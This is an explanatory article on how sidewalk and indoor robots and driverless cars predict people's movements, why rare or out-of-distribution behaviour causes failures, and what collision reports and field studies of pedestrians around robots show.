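# Out-of-distribution data for robot safety in public spaces and the coverage of rare human behaviour

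## How a robot anticipates people, and what counts as out of distribution

Delivery robots, cleaning machines, hospital couriers and a small number of humanoids now work in places where anyone may walk. To avoid hitting people, a robot has to estimate where each person nearby will be over the next few seconds. Much of the software that makes this estimate was trained on recorded or simulated examples of people walking. It tends to work well when the people near the robot behave like those in the examples, but some behave differently, for instance by turning round, crouching or running after a child.

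Engineers call input of this kind out-of-distribution, or OOD, though they use the term loosely for several different problems. A related term, "atypical", describes behaviour that is rare or absent in a given body of data. It does not imply anything improper about the person. For example, a woman on crutches is atypical for a robot if its training data include nobody on crutches.

### How many robots, and where

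Robot counts come from operators, a trade federation and a market forecaster, and they measure different things. Starship Technologies (2026) reported in June that it had more than 3,000 sidewalk robots in over 300 locations and eight countries. *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*, in the Swedish outlet Realtid, puts the fleet at 2,414 at the end of 2025 and says each robot weighs about 35 kg and has a top speed of 6 km/h. Serve Robotics, an American rival, has 2,000 robots, but only 792 worked on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Serve Robotics expands DoorDash deal, adds Grubhub post-Uber Split*. The number working each day is the relevant one for estimating how many people meet a robot.

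Serve Robotics' *Serve Launches Robot Delivery with Wonder* (2026) lists Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta, Dallas, Miami, Washington and San Jose among Serve's markets. By May, Serve had more than 500 robots in 40 Los Angeles neighbourhoods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). A third company, Coco Robotics (2026), planned in February to have thousands of robots by the end of the year, some of them in bike lanes and on roads. MyJoyOnline lists Britain, Japan, South Korea and Germany among the countries with delivery robots on their pavements.

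The research firm Transforma Insights estimates 28,000 automated urban delivery vehicles worldwide in 2025 and 559,000 by 2035, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. A year earlier, the firm had forecast 2.1 million by 2034, so its projections deserve little weight.

Figures for indoor robots are larger and vaguer. In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, the International Federation of Robotics counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, including about 7,000 full-size humanoids. The count comes from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale it up to the whole industry. Nearly half of the robots carry goods, and many of those probably never meet the public. The federation's release for the previous year, *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*, lists indoor transport away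 from public traffic as the most important use in that class. It also reports more than 42,000 hospitality robots sold in 2024, a category that covers guides and information points in public buildings.

### One encounter, stage by stage

A man leaves a shop and crosses the sidewalk a few metres in front of a delivery robot. The robot's software has planned a path behind him. He drops a glove, turns back to get it, and steps into the space the robot is about to enter.

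The detector runs first, and many times a second it takes in a camera image or laser scan and outputs boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence score. While the man walks upright, his score is high. When he bends down, his outline changes, and the score may fall below the threshold for keeping a detection, so that for a moment the robot has no record of anyone there.

A single box has no speed or direction, so a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one path per person. When a box goes missing, the tracker can fill the gap by extrapolating from the last known position. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) tested this by feeding identical detections to six open-source trackers and one of their own, using robot recordings of pedestrians on a university campus. After one second without detections, the best open-source tracker still had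 the right person in roughly the right place in 45.4% of cases, compared with 37.0% for their own and less than 1% for the other five. Several of those five recover the person once detections return, but until then the rest of the software receives nothing usable. Their own tracker keeps extrapolating for up to two seconds if the person's recent movement was easy to predict. That suits most walkers, but it can also make the tracker extrapolate wrongly for longest when someone walks steadily and then turns back during the gap.

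The robot next predicts each person's trajectory. The simplest method is the constant-velocity model, which assumes that a person will keep their present speed and direction. *ZONDA* (2026), an indoor navigation system, uses it to predict each pedestrian's path over the next three seconds. If the man was walking at 1.3 metres per second, the model predicts a position 3.9 metres further on, but he is actually on his way back.

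A model that also estimates acceleration would detect the stop sooner. *SANDO* (2026), a planner for unknown environments, uses such a model to estimate present motion but assumes constant velocity for the forecast, because an error in acceleration shifts the predicted position by an amount that grows faster over time. An error δv in speed shifts the position by δv·t after t seconds, while an error δa in acceleration shifts it by ½·δa·t². With plausible errors of 0.3 m/s and 1 m/s², the shifts after three seconds are 0.9 metres and 4.5 metres. Learned predictors can use more information, such as the paths of other people nearby, but a model that uses only past positions cannot predict a dropped glove.

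The planner then chooses a path and speed. In *ZONDA*, it marks each person and their predicted path as occupied, adds a margin of 0.5 metres, and searches for a route through the remaining space. It treats the space behind the man as free. If he stops dead, the gap between his real and predicted positions grows at 1.3 metres per second and exceeds the margin in about 0.4 seconds. If he walks back at the same pace, this takes half as long. Predictions are continually updated, so the danger lasts only until the chain registers the change, but at 6 km/h the robot covers 0.8 metres in half a second.

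*NavG* (2025) describes almost this encounter with a real robot in a lobby. The robot had planned to pass behind a pedestrian, who deliberately stopped. Perception errors added to the problem, and the software found too little room, so the robot halted and tried to reverse. Nobody was hurt, but this was a single staged run. The usual last resort is a fail-safe stop, in which the robot halts because it senses danger or cannot judge the situation. When a Serve robot gets stuck, a remote pilot or a worker on the street can step in.

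### How an error travels down the chain

Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, measured how much each stage contributes to a wrong decision. They placed simulated stationary robots in public video of pedestrians and tested whether a simple rule would trigger a stop whenever someone came within half a metre. In one street scene, with their best method for locating people, the rule missed 56.7% of the dangerous moments. Missing positions accounted for 33.0 percentage points of this and wrong positions for 23.7. In a second scene, the figures were 64.2 and 13.3 points.

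Those totals don't show how a working robot would perform, because the cameras looked down from above and the detector had been trained on ordinary photographs. The order of importance still matters, since no later stage can react to a person the detector misses. A poor detector can even improve the score for unnecessary stops, because the people it misses cannot trigger them.

When Taiwo and Ekechi applied constant velocity to hand-annotated positions in the street scene, the typical error after two seconds was 0.39 metres. With camera-derived positions, it was 1.46 metres even after filtering. For ordinary walkers, then, most of the error came from measurement and little from the assumption that people keep going. But averages like these hide rare behaviour, such as a man turning back.

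Another weakness of learned predictors is that most train on clean, annotated paths but then receive the jittery output of a tracker, as Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*. Tracking errors also tend to persist from one frame to the next, so they can resemble real movement. The paper's remedy is to pass an estimate of uncertainty along with each position. *CoCoNav* (2026) addresses the problem nearer the planner, with error bounds that adapt to a predictor's recent errors. It regulates how often the true position falls inside those bounds, but again only as a long-run average.

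Some systems replace the whole chain with one network that turns sensor data directly into motion commands. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues note in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) that such a network gives no explicit forecast of what people will do. Without one, engineers have a harder time finding out what went wrong.

### Why a good average can hide a dangerous case

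The training distribution describes which situations the data-collection process produces, and how often. The deployment distribution describes what the robot meets in service. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) defines a distribution shift as occurring when test data come from a different distribution than the training data, and calls those test data out-of-distribution (OOD). It also notes that the field has no agreed precise definition of OOD and often leaves the meaning implicit.

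For safety, the quantity of interest is expected harm per encounter:

H = Σ p(b) × f(b) × s(b)

The sum runs over every kind of behaviour b, where p(b) is how often it occurs in deployment, f(b) is the chance that the robot fails when it does, and s(b) is how bad such a failure is. An ordinary accuracy score leaves out s(b) and takes its frequencies from the test data.

The table below uses invented numbers for one million encounters and two versions of a robot's software. A "contact" is a failure in which the robot touches the person.

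| What the person does | Encounters | Severity of a contact | Contacts, version A | Harm, version A | Contacts, version B | Harm, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps walking | 950,000 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Slows or stops | 49,000 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Turns back at close range | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 500 | 70 | 700 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 120 | 570 | 105 | 735 |

Version A avoids contact in 99.988% of encounters, but 88% of the harm it does comes from the one encounter in a thousand in which the person turns back. Version B has fewer contacts overall and would rank higher on a leaderboard, but it does 29% more harm. A test on 2,000 recorded encounters would include about two people who turn back, and probably neither would touch the robot.

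If version A is moved to a street outside a school where people turn back ten times as often, harm from that row rises from 500 to about 5,000, even though the code is the same. Describing real encounters would take hundreds of rows, most with tiny frequencies. Engineers call these rare rows the long tail, meaning kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

### Four situations that share one name

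The man with the glove can illustrate all four, and each calls for a different remedy.

Suppose the training recordings include a dozen people who turned back. The behaviour is rare but technically in-distribution, and the model may still handle it badly. Sinha and colleagues stress that a model can fail on rare inputs even when the training and deployment distributions are identical, because every dataset is finite. More recordings should help, and giving the dozen examples extra weight in training may help too.

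Suppose instead that nobody in the recordings turned back. If a researcher had told volunteers to walk between two marks, the process could hardly have produced a dropped glove, and the behaviour is OOD in the full sense. If the recordings cover an ordinary week on a busy street, someone could have turned back and nobody happened to. In both cases the model has no example to learn from, and a test on the same recordings cannot expose the gap. (Statisticians have ways to estimate how much behaviour a sample has missed.)

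A familiar behaviour can also occur in a new place. A model may be trained on thousands of people turning back on a campus by day and then used to predict the same behaviour on a station platform at night. Sinha and colleagues use the term covariate shift for a change in the inputs that does not alter the relation between input and correct answer. Sometimes that relation changes too. For example, where people usually pass on the left, the same approach leads to a different next step. The natural remedy is to run trials in the new place.

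Finally, the man may pick up his glove behind a parked van and walk out at a normal pace. His behaviour is ordinary and the training data may contain many examples of it, but the van blocked the sensors' view of him. Further recordings of people walking will do little for this case, but driving more slowly past blind spots will help.

Researchers often group these cases together. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a simulation study with a road vehicle, includes five difficult pedestrians: one hesitates, one suddenly accelerates, one turns back, one stops mid-crossing, and one rushes out from behind an obstacle. A single collision rate over all five would combine failures to predict what a pedestrian will do with failures to see the pedestrian.

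These labels depend on the model as well as the behaviour. Turning back is OOD for a model whose training data lack it, but routine for another model on the same sidewalk whose data include it. The label can also differ between stages of one robot, because the detector and the predictor are usually trained on different datasets. A crouching man may be OOD for the detector but not for the predictor. The constant-velocity model has no training data, so nothing is strictly OOD for it, yet it fails whenever someone turns. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues recommend asking in which situations a particular model is competent, as well as what is OOD for it.

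### Why sidewalks and halls differ from roads

Much of the research on tracking and prediction developed around cars. Roads have lanes, signals and rules of priority, which limit what people are likely to do. A sidewalk or station hall has few formal rules, and the robot's status there is unsettled. More than 20 American states legally treat delivery robots as pedestrians, according to Engadget. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados list the physical differences: people are close to the robot, they often do not walk in straight lines, and the crowd blocks the sensors' view.

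Where a robot should go also depends on whether people standing still are in a conversation or a queue. The gap between two people talking is free space on the robot's map, but a considerate pedestrian would not walk through it. In *SidewalkBench* (2026), a test of models that steer from camera images, the average success rate was 30.6% with a single person standing in the way, 17.2% with people in conversation, and 12.2% with a queue.

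The biggest difference is that people on foot respond to the robot at once and at close range. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of transit spaces, describes a cleaning robot that halted at an airport gate. The passengers could not tell whether it was waiting for them and began to walk round it, but it then set off in a direction that conflicted with their new path. So even a fail-safe stop changes what people do next, which the software has to predict. The pedestrian recordings that Taiwo and Ekechi used contain no robot, so the people in them react only to one another. A predictor trained on such recordings faces a distribution shift as soon as people can see its robot.

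## What collision reports show about unexpected behaviour

### West Hollywood: a robot that tried to give way

On 12 September 2025, a Serve delivery robot and Mark Chaney, a man with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter, got in each other's way on a sidewalk in West Hollywood, California, and collided. Chaney was filming with his phone, and the video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, according to a Los Angeles Times report carried by Disability Scoop as *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*.

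Chaney says the robot blocked him whichever way he moved, then crossed the sidewalk to cut him off, which looked intentional to him. Serve Robotics said its software for predicting pedestrians' intentions, which is meant to let the robot give way, had instead made it obstruct him. Moments later, the robot sensed a pedestrian close by and stopped completely, which Serve calls its fail-safe state. Chaney was accelerating to get round the robot and drove into it. He said his scooter had malfunctioned ever since. Some viewers accused him of staging the collision for money, which he denies.

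The failure was therefore in trajectory prediction or in how the planner used it. Serve did not say which, and the two need different repairs. The software may have predicted the wrong path, for instance because it had learned from people on foot and a scooter speeds up and turns differently. In that case, recordings of scooter users should help. Or each prediction may have been reasonable when the software made it but wrong a moment later because Chaney was reacting to the robot, as when two people who meet in a corridor keep stepping the same way. More recordings of scooters would do little about that, but a rule that the robot picks one side and keeps to it might help. Chaney's description of repeated blocking fits the second explanation better, but only the robot's logs could show which is correct.

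Serve also said it designs and tests its robots to navigate safely around wheelchairs and similar devices. It did not describe those tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included a scooter user trying to overtake.

The robot was already in the way, and its stop then caused a collision. People take roughly one second to react to something unexpected and begin to brake, and at 6 km/h they cover about 1.7 metres in that time. If the robot halts closer than that, the person will probably hit it. Serve promised improvements in response but gave no details.

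### Tempe: a pedestrian the software kept relabelling

The most detailed public record of a prediction failure comes from a road vehicle. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the software's output at each moment, and published the result in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

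The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact and roughly 350 feet away. After that, most of the labels the software gave her were based on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its movement so far and a typical goal for its label. For example, the typical goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane.

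| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
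| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the woman's movement history and treated her as a new object. Without that history it could not calculate her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software used the typical goal of a vehicle or bicycle to predict that she would move along the road, while she was walking across it.

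Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, but a correct label would have solved only part of the problem. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

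The woman appears to have crossed at a steady walk, which is easy to predict. A constant-velocity model that tracked her without interruption would probably have predicted several seconds ahead that she would be in the car's lane. The system's labels for her may have kept changing partly because its training data included few people pushing bicycles, but that is a guess.

Uber's test-car operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing between junctions on those streets. The company had trained the operators with motorised dummies that stood in for such pedestrians, and its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. So Uber knew of the behaviour, and its recordings presumably contained many examples. More examples would have made little difference, because the software discarded a person's tracking history whenever that person's label changed and could not assign a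 goal to someone crossing mid-block.

The planner's design made the outcome worse. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant for the software to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but no alarm sounded during it. If the maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s² could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software was not designed to brake hard only to make the impact less severe. When the delay ended, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 39 mph.

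Based on the logged speeds, the car travelled about 22 metres between recognising the emergency and hitting the woman. If it had braked at 7 m/s² over that whole distance instead of waiting one second, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. However, Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³ and removed the one-second delay.

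Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, a standard car either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably.

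The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Anyone who sorts crashes by official cause would file this one under driver distraction and miss the prediction failure.

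Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to consider that a pedestrian may intend to cross mid-block. When the company replayed the crash with a version from September 2018, the software identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence that the changes would work in other situations, because Uber ran the test itself, used the crash that had prompted the changes, and tested several changes at once.

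### Santa Monica: a child the car could not see

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked and struck her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries that did not require transport to hospital.

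Her behaviour was dangerous but familiar to engineers. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, has for years tested cars with a child dummy that runs out from behind parked vehicles. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes Waymo's method for testing sudden conflicts that other road users start. The difficulty in Santa Monica was occlusion. The SUV hid the girl from the car's sensors, as the parked van hides the man who walks out from behind it.

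Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, detection and braking both worked well.

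Waymo's comparison still cannot show whether the car should have been doing 17 mph there at all. The model behind it, introduced in Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness* (2026), a study that applies the model to reconstructed fatal crashes, notes that no such driver exists in the human population, so in one respect the standard is demanding. But the study also explains that the modelled driver is assumed to have done whatever the automated car did before the conflict began, so in Santa Monica it also arrives at 17 mph. A real driver who saw a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time might already have slowed down.

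Some rough arithmetic shows how much that could matter. A car that approaches at speed v₀ and brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d hits at a speed v given by

v² = v₀² − 2ad

From Waymo's figures, twice the deceleration times the braking distance (2ad) is at least 17² − 6² = 253 mph². Since 15² is only 225, a car approaching at 15 mph and braking from the same point would have stopped before reaching the child. For the modelled human driver, who brakes later, 2ad is 17² − 14² = 93 mph². At an approach speed of 12 mph, that driver would have hit her at about 7 mph, close to the Waymo's 6 mph. These calculations use rounded speeds and ignore the extra time a slower car gives a child to get clear. That time might have mattered here, because she came from the car's left and had crossed most of its width when it hit her.

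The 15 mph in this example was also the speed limit in a school zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site. The NTSB placed the crash itself in a 25 mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the published figures do not establish it. At a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s², a car needs about 6 metres to go from 15 to 17 mph, and 40 feet is 12 metres, so the car could have sped up after leaving the 15 mph zone. The car's speed log would show whether it did.

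The cues besides the speed limit included other children, several double-parked vehicles and a crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). The article adds that, according to police, the girl crossed away from the guard and outside the crosswalk. However, Billy Riggs, who directs a research programme on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026) that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit and many human drivers in school zones do not. The Waymo may well have done better than a typical driver would have, but worse than a careful one.

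The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26001) on 28 January 2026, titled *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*. It covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious given the school, the hour and the children nearby, how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, and whether it keeps to posted speed limits. The agency will also examine Waymo's response after the impact.

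PE26001 appears to be still open in early December 2026, with no published finding or announced move to the next stage. Waymo has replied to NHTSA's questions, but every answer is blank in the public copy. The NTSB also lists its investigation of the crash as ongoing in *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) covers a newer, separate NHTSA inquiry about school buses.

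Waymo has since introduced a reference model, developed with TU Delft, that it says can represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether (Waymo, 2026). In principle, the model could estimate how fast such a driver would have been going in Santa Monica before the girl appeared.

### Jersey City and Xinjiang: is training data involved at all?

At about 5 p.m. on 22 October 2025, a 32-year-old man cycling home from work in Jersey City, New Jersey, collided with an Uber Eats delivery robot made by Avride. According to 이 (2026), who drew on NBC and NJ.com for the South Korean daily Seoul Shinmun, the rider says the robot suddenly cut in front of him and he went over the handlebars, landed on his head and shoulder, and suffered concussion and a broken collarbone. A witness parking nearby saw him and the bicycle in the air. The robot then began to move off to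 finish its delivery, and bystanders blocked it with their legs.

The rider plans to sue. Avride confirmed an accident between a cyclist and one of its robots, but declined to discuss details because of the legal proceedings. It said it programs its robots to follow traffic law and safety rules strictly.

No published source identifies which stage failed. The detector may have missed the bicycle, the predictor may have underestimated its speed, or the planner may have treated the gap as large enough. The rider's account includes no unusual behaviour, since cycling home at rush hour is common. If training data played a part, the most likely explanation is that the software was trained mostly on people on foot, but this is also speculation.

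Speed would make this encounter hard for any robot, however it was trained. At its top speed of 8 km/h, the Avride robot takes about 1.4 seconds to cross a lane three metres wide. A cyclist at 20 km/h covers about 7.5 metres in that time. According to the newspaper, Avride says on its website that ultrasonic sensors stop the robot at once when something unexpected appears in its path, and promises that it never collides with people or obstacles. The ultrasonic sensors on Uber's car in Tempe had a range of 5 metres. If Avride's are similar, they would detect the cyclist 0.9 seconds before contact, and a robot that stopped then would be standing in the cyclist's way. Before crossing a cyclist's path, a robot has to use other sensors to look much further ahead.

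*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) describes the second case, shown in a video from China's Xinjiang region that was circulating in early June 2026. A Unitree G1 robot weighing about 70 pounds was performing for a crowd when it delivered a spinning kick to the stomach of a boy who was watching. He collapsed but was not seriously hurt. According to the subheading, engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended", but the article does not name them or give a cause for the kick.

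A spinning kick at a show is most likely a stored routine that a handler starts. If so, the robot was not predicting where anyone would go. The engineers' phrase would also make sense, because the robot would have carried out its routine correctly with a child in the way. The boy was standing and watching, as people do at demonstrations. A rope several metres from the robot, or a sensor that blocks the routine whenever someone is within reach, would have prevented the injury. The case is relevant to robot safety, but it is poor evidence about out-of-distribution behaviour unless the organisers disclose that the robot was choosing its own movements.

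### What operators have to report

A federal order, NHTSA's SGO 2021-01, requires companies that operate automated road vehicles to report certain crashes. Waymo contacted the agency on the day of the Santa Monica crash, voluntarily by its own account, and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA cites that report as its reason for opening PE26001.

The public can read a redacted version. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* gives the month, the city, the vehicle model, a speed of 6 mph, the severity of the injury and confirmation that the automated system was driving. It also includes a short narrative without the exact date or street names. Even redacted reports can be used to count some types of incident. KQED used federal records to establish that the Santa Monica incident was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child.

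The order does not seem to cover robots built for sidewalks. It applies to motor vehicles, which US law defines as vehicles manufactured primarily for use on public streets, roads and highways, and many states treat sidewalk robots as pedestrians. Any duty to report a collision would then come from the state law or city permit under which the robot operates, and the terms vary by location. It is harder to tell whether the order covers robots that also use bike lanes and roads, as Coco Robotics plans for some of its fleet.

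The public learned of the West Hollywood collision from Chaney's own video, and of the Jersey City one from news coverage of a planned lawsuit. The rider's lawyer believes it is the first reported injury from a delivery robot in New Jersey. That may be true, but a register of incidents would be better evidence than a lawyer's impression.

### Rates, near misses and undisclosed causes

Calculating a collision rate requires a count of encounters as well as collisions. Two recorded contacts between Waymo vehicles and children could be a good record or a bad one, depending on how many children the cars have passed. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had driven through a school zone, which would have given a rough denominator, but that answer is one of the blank ones. For sidewalk robots, even the number of collisions is uncertain. Serve's fleet size does not show how many scooter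 users its robots meet in a day, or how many of them get past without trouble.

The collisions that become public are also unrepresentative. Chaney happened to be filming, the cyclist was badly hurt and found a lawyer, and the robot in Xinjiang was performing in front of cameras. When a wheelchair user turns back because a robot is blocking the kerb ramp, there is probably no record outside the company's own logs, and perhaps none there either. Public cases therefore lean towards severe or strange events and are weak evidence of which behaviours most often cause trouble.

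Uber's records from before the Tempe crash show that past collisions can be a poor guide to the next one. Between September 2016 and March 2018, the company logged 37 other crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit a bollard in one incident and a parked car in another, and in the remaining two a passer-by vandalised it while it stood still. None involved hitting a pedestrian, so a safety team that studied only these records would have worried about rear-end collisions instead.

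The warning signs were near misses, in which someone crossed mid-block and the operator braked or the person got clear in time. Uber's operators could use a tablet to flag unusual behaviour by the software, so the company could record such events. Companies seldom publish these logs. NHTSA's request to Waymo includes incidents that the company considers not reportable under the federal order, which suggests that the agency sees value in them.

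The cause of a collision is the hardest thing for outsiders to learn. The NTSB could trace the error in the Tempe crash to discarded movement history only because it spent 20 months investigating and had the car's internal data. Without that data, the crash would have looked like a failure to see a woman in the dark, and the obvious remedy would have been better sensors or more night-time recordings. Serve has disclosed which system went wrong in West Hollywood, but not what that system predicted. To tell an unfamiliar behaviour from a design fault, an investigator needs to compare the path the software predicted for the person, moment by moment, with the path the person took. NHTSA has asked Waymo for synchronised video that shows both paths.

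## Field observation of how people behave around robots

Researchers who watch a street also see the encounters in which nothing goes wrong, which collision reports leave out. Their observations could in principle be used to estimate p(b), the frequency of each behaviour in the formula for expected harm. But most field researchers describe what people did without counting it, and the few published percentages depend heavily on how the researchers sorted people into categories.

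### Children and a robot in an Osaka mall

*Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) describes how children treated a social robot, one designed to interact with people, while it worked in a shopping mall in Osaka. Children persistently blocked its way, and some insulted, kicked or punched it.

The team built a statistical model that estimates the risk of such episodes from how long people have been interacting with the robot, how many pedestrians are around, and whether those nearby are shorter or taller than 1.4 metres, which roughly separates children from adults. The risk is high when children stay with the robot and no adult is close. The robot used this model and a simulator of pedestrian movement to predict abuse and leave before it started, heading for a busier area or a taller person. In a trial in the mall, this reduced the number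 of abusive episodes.

The mall model uses the social situation to estimate whether children are likely to start a game of blocking the robot, which gives the robot time to move away at an ordinary speed. A trajectory predictor that looks three seconds ahead can at best show that a child is about to step in front of the robot. However, the mall model also needs the height and position of everyone nearby, which a knee-high delivery robot would struggle to measure in a crowd.

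The escape strategy may not work outdoors either. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sharing the Sidewalk* that a narrow sidewalk may leave the robot no room to escape and nobody to move towards, and that erratic evasion could cause problems for other pedestrians.

In a related study, researchers watched a robot in a mall hallway for 13 days and obtained usable interviews from 23 children who had seriously abused it. That is nearly two a day, and it is a minimum because it excludes children who walked off or gave no usable answer. Calculating the share of children who abused the robot would also require knowing how many passed it and left it alone. Most of the children interviewed had acted out of curiosity about the robot's reactions or because they enjoyed the abuse. A robot that reacts visibly may prolong abuse motivated by this curiosity.

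### Delivery robots in Pittsburgh, England and Seoul

Weinberg and colleagues observed a city pilot of small Kiwibot delivery robots in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, from June to December 2021. They watched for 25 hours over 16 visits to three neighbourhoods, took field notes and interviewed eight passers-by. They grouped their notes by theme, so the study describes kinds of behaviour but not how common each one was.

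In one encounter, a mother and four children walked towards a robot, which stopped a foot or two away. All five circled it, bent down to look and stayed for more than a minute. In another, two boys pushed and pulled a robot about two feet. They then ran to a second robot, stood in front of it, pressed their hands against it and asked whether it could see them.

Other people helped the robots. One woman found a robot with a wheel stuck at the edge of the sidewalk. She put her face right next to it to look, spoke to it and lifted it out. Another, who was on the phone, used her foot to free a robot that was sounding a siren and displaying "HELP ME". A construction worker raised a vacuum tube that lay across the sidewalk so that a robot could pass underneath. Even friendly help can put a crouching person's hands and face within centimetres of a machine that may drive off as soon as its wheels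 are free.

The observers saw no collisions or near collisions, but the pilot's records list 17 incidents involving members of the public. The paper itemises 15 of them: seven people kicked a robot, three flipped one over or threw it into a dumpster, three committed vandalism such as graffiti, and robots collided with one vehicle and one seated café customer. The robots made about 1,400 trips, nearly all of them simulated deliveries without cargo, or roughly 80 trips per recorded incident. The records rely on reports from residents and operators, so the true number of incidents may be higher. Observers can't be confident of seeing even one such incident in 25 hours, let alone of measuring how often they happen.

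For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) followed Starship robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England. They recorded about 12 hours of video over three days and compared it with notes from a week in Tallinn, Estonia. They replayed short clips to work out how each person's movement responded to the robot's, moment by moment. They found that most people barely attended to the robots. Some pedestrians squeezed past lampposts to leave a robot room, and one person stopped to press a crossing button for it. But children blocked a robot while they inspected it, and one pedestrian pulled on a robot's antenna.

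In one clip, a window cleaner saw a robot coming, stopped work and stepped aside to let it through. The robot slowed down, so he told it to hurry up and gave it a small kick. An observer who coded only the kick would have recorded abuse, but the full sequence shows that the cleaner made room and became impatient when the robot did not use it. Some of the seven kicks in Pittsburgh may have had a similar history, which a list of incidents cannot show.

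In another clip, a person following a robot almost walked into it when it braked abruptly at some floor markings, with no visible obstruction. The danger is similar to that in West Hollywood, where a robot stopped and left a scooter user too little room.

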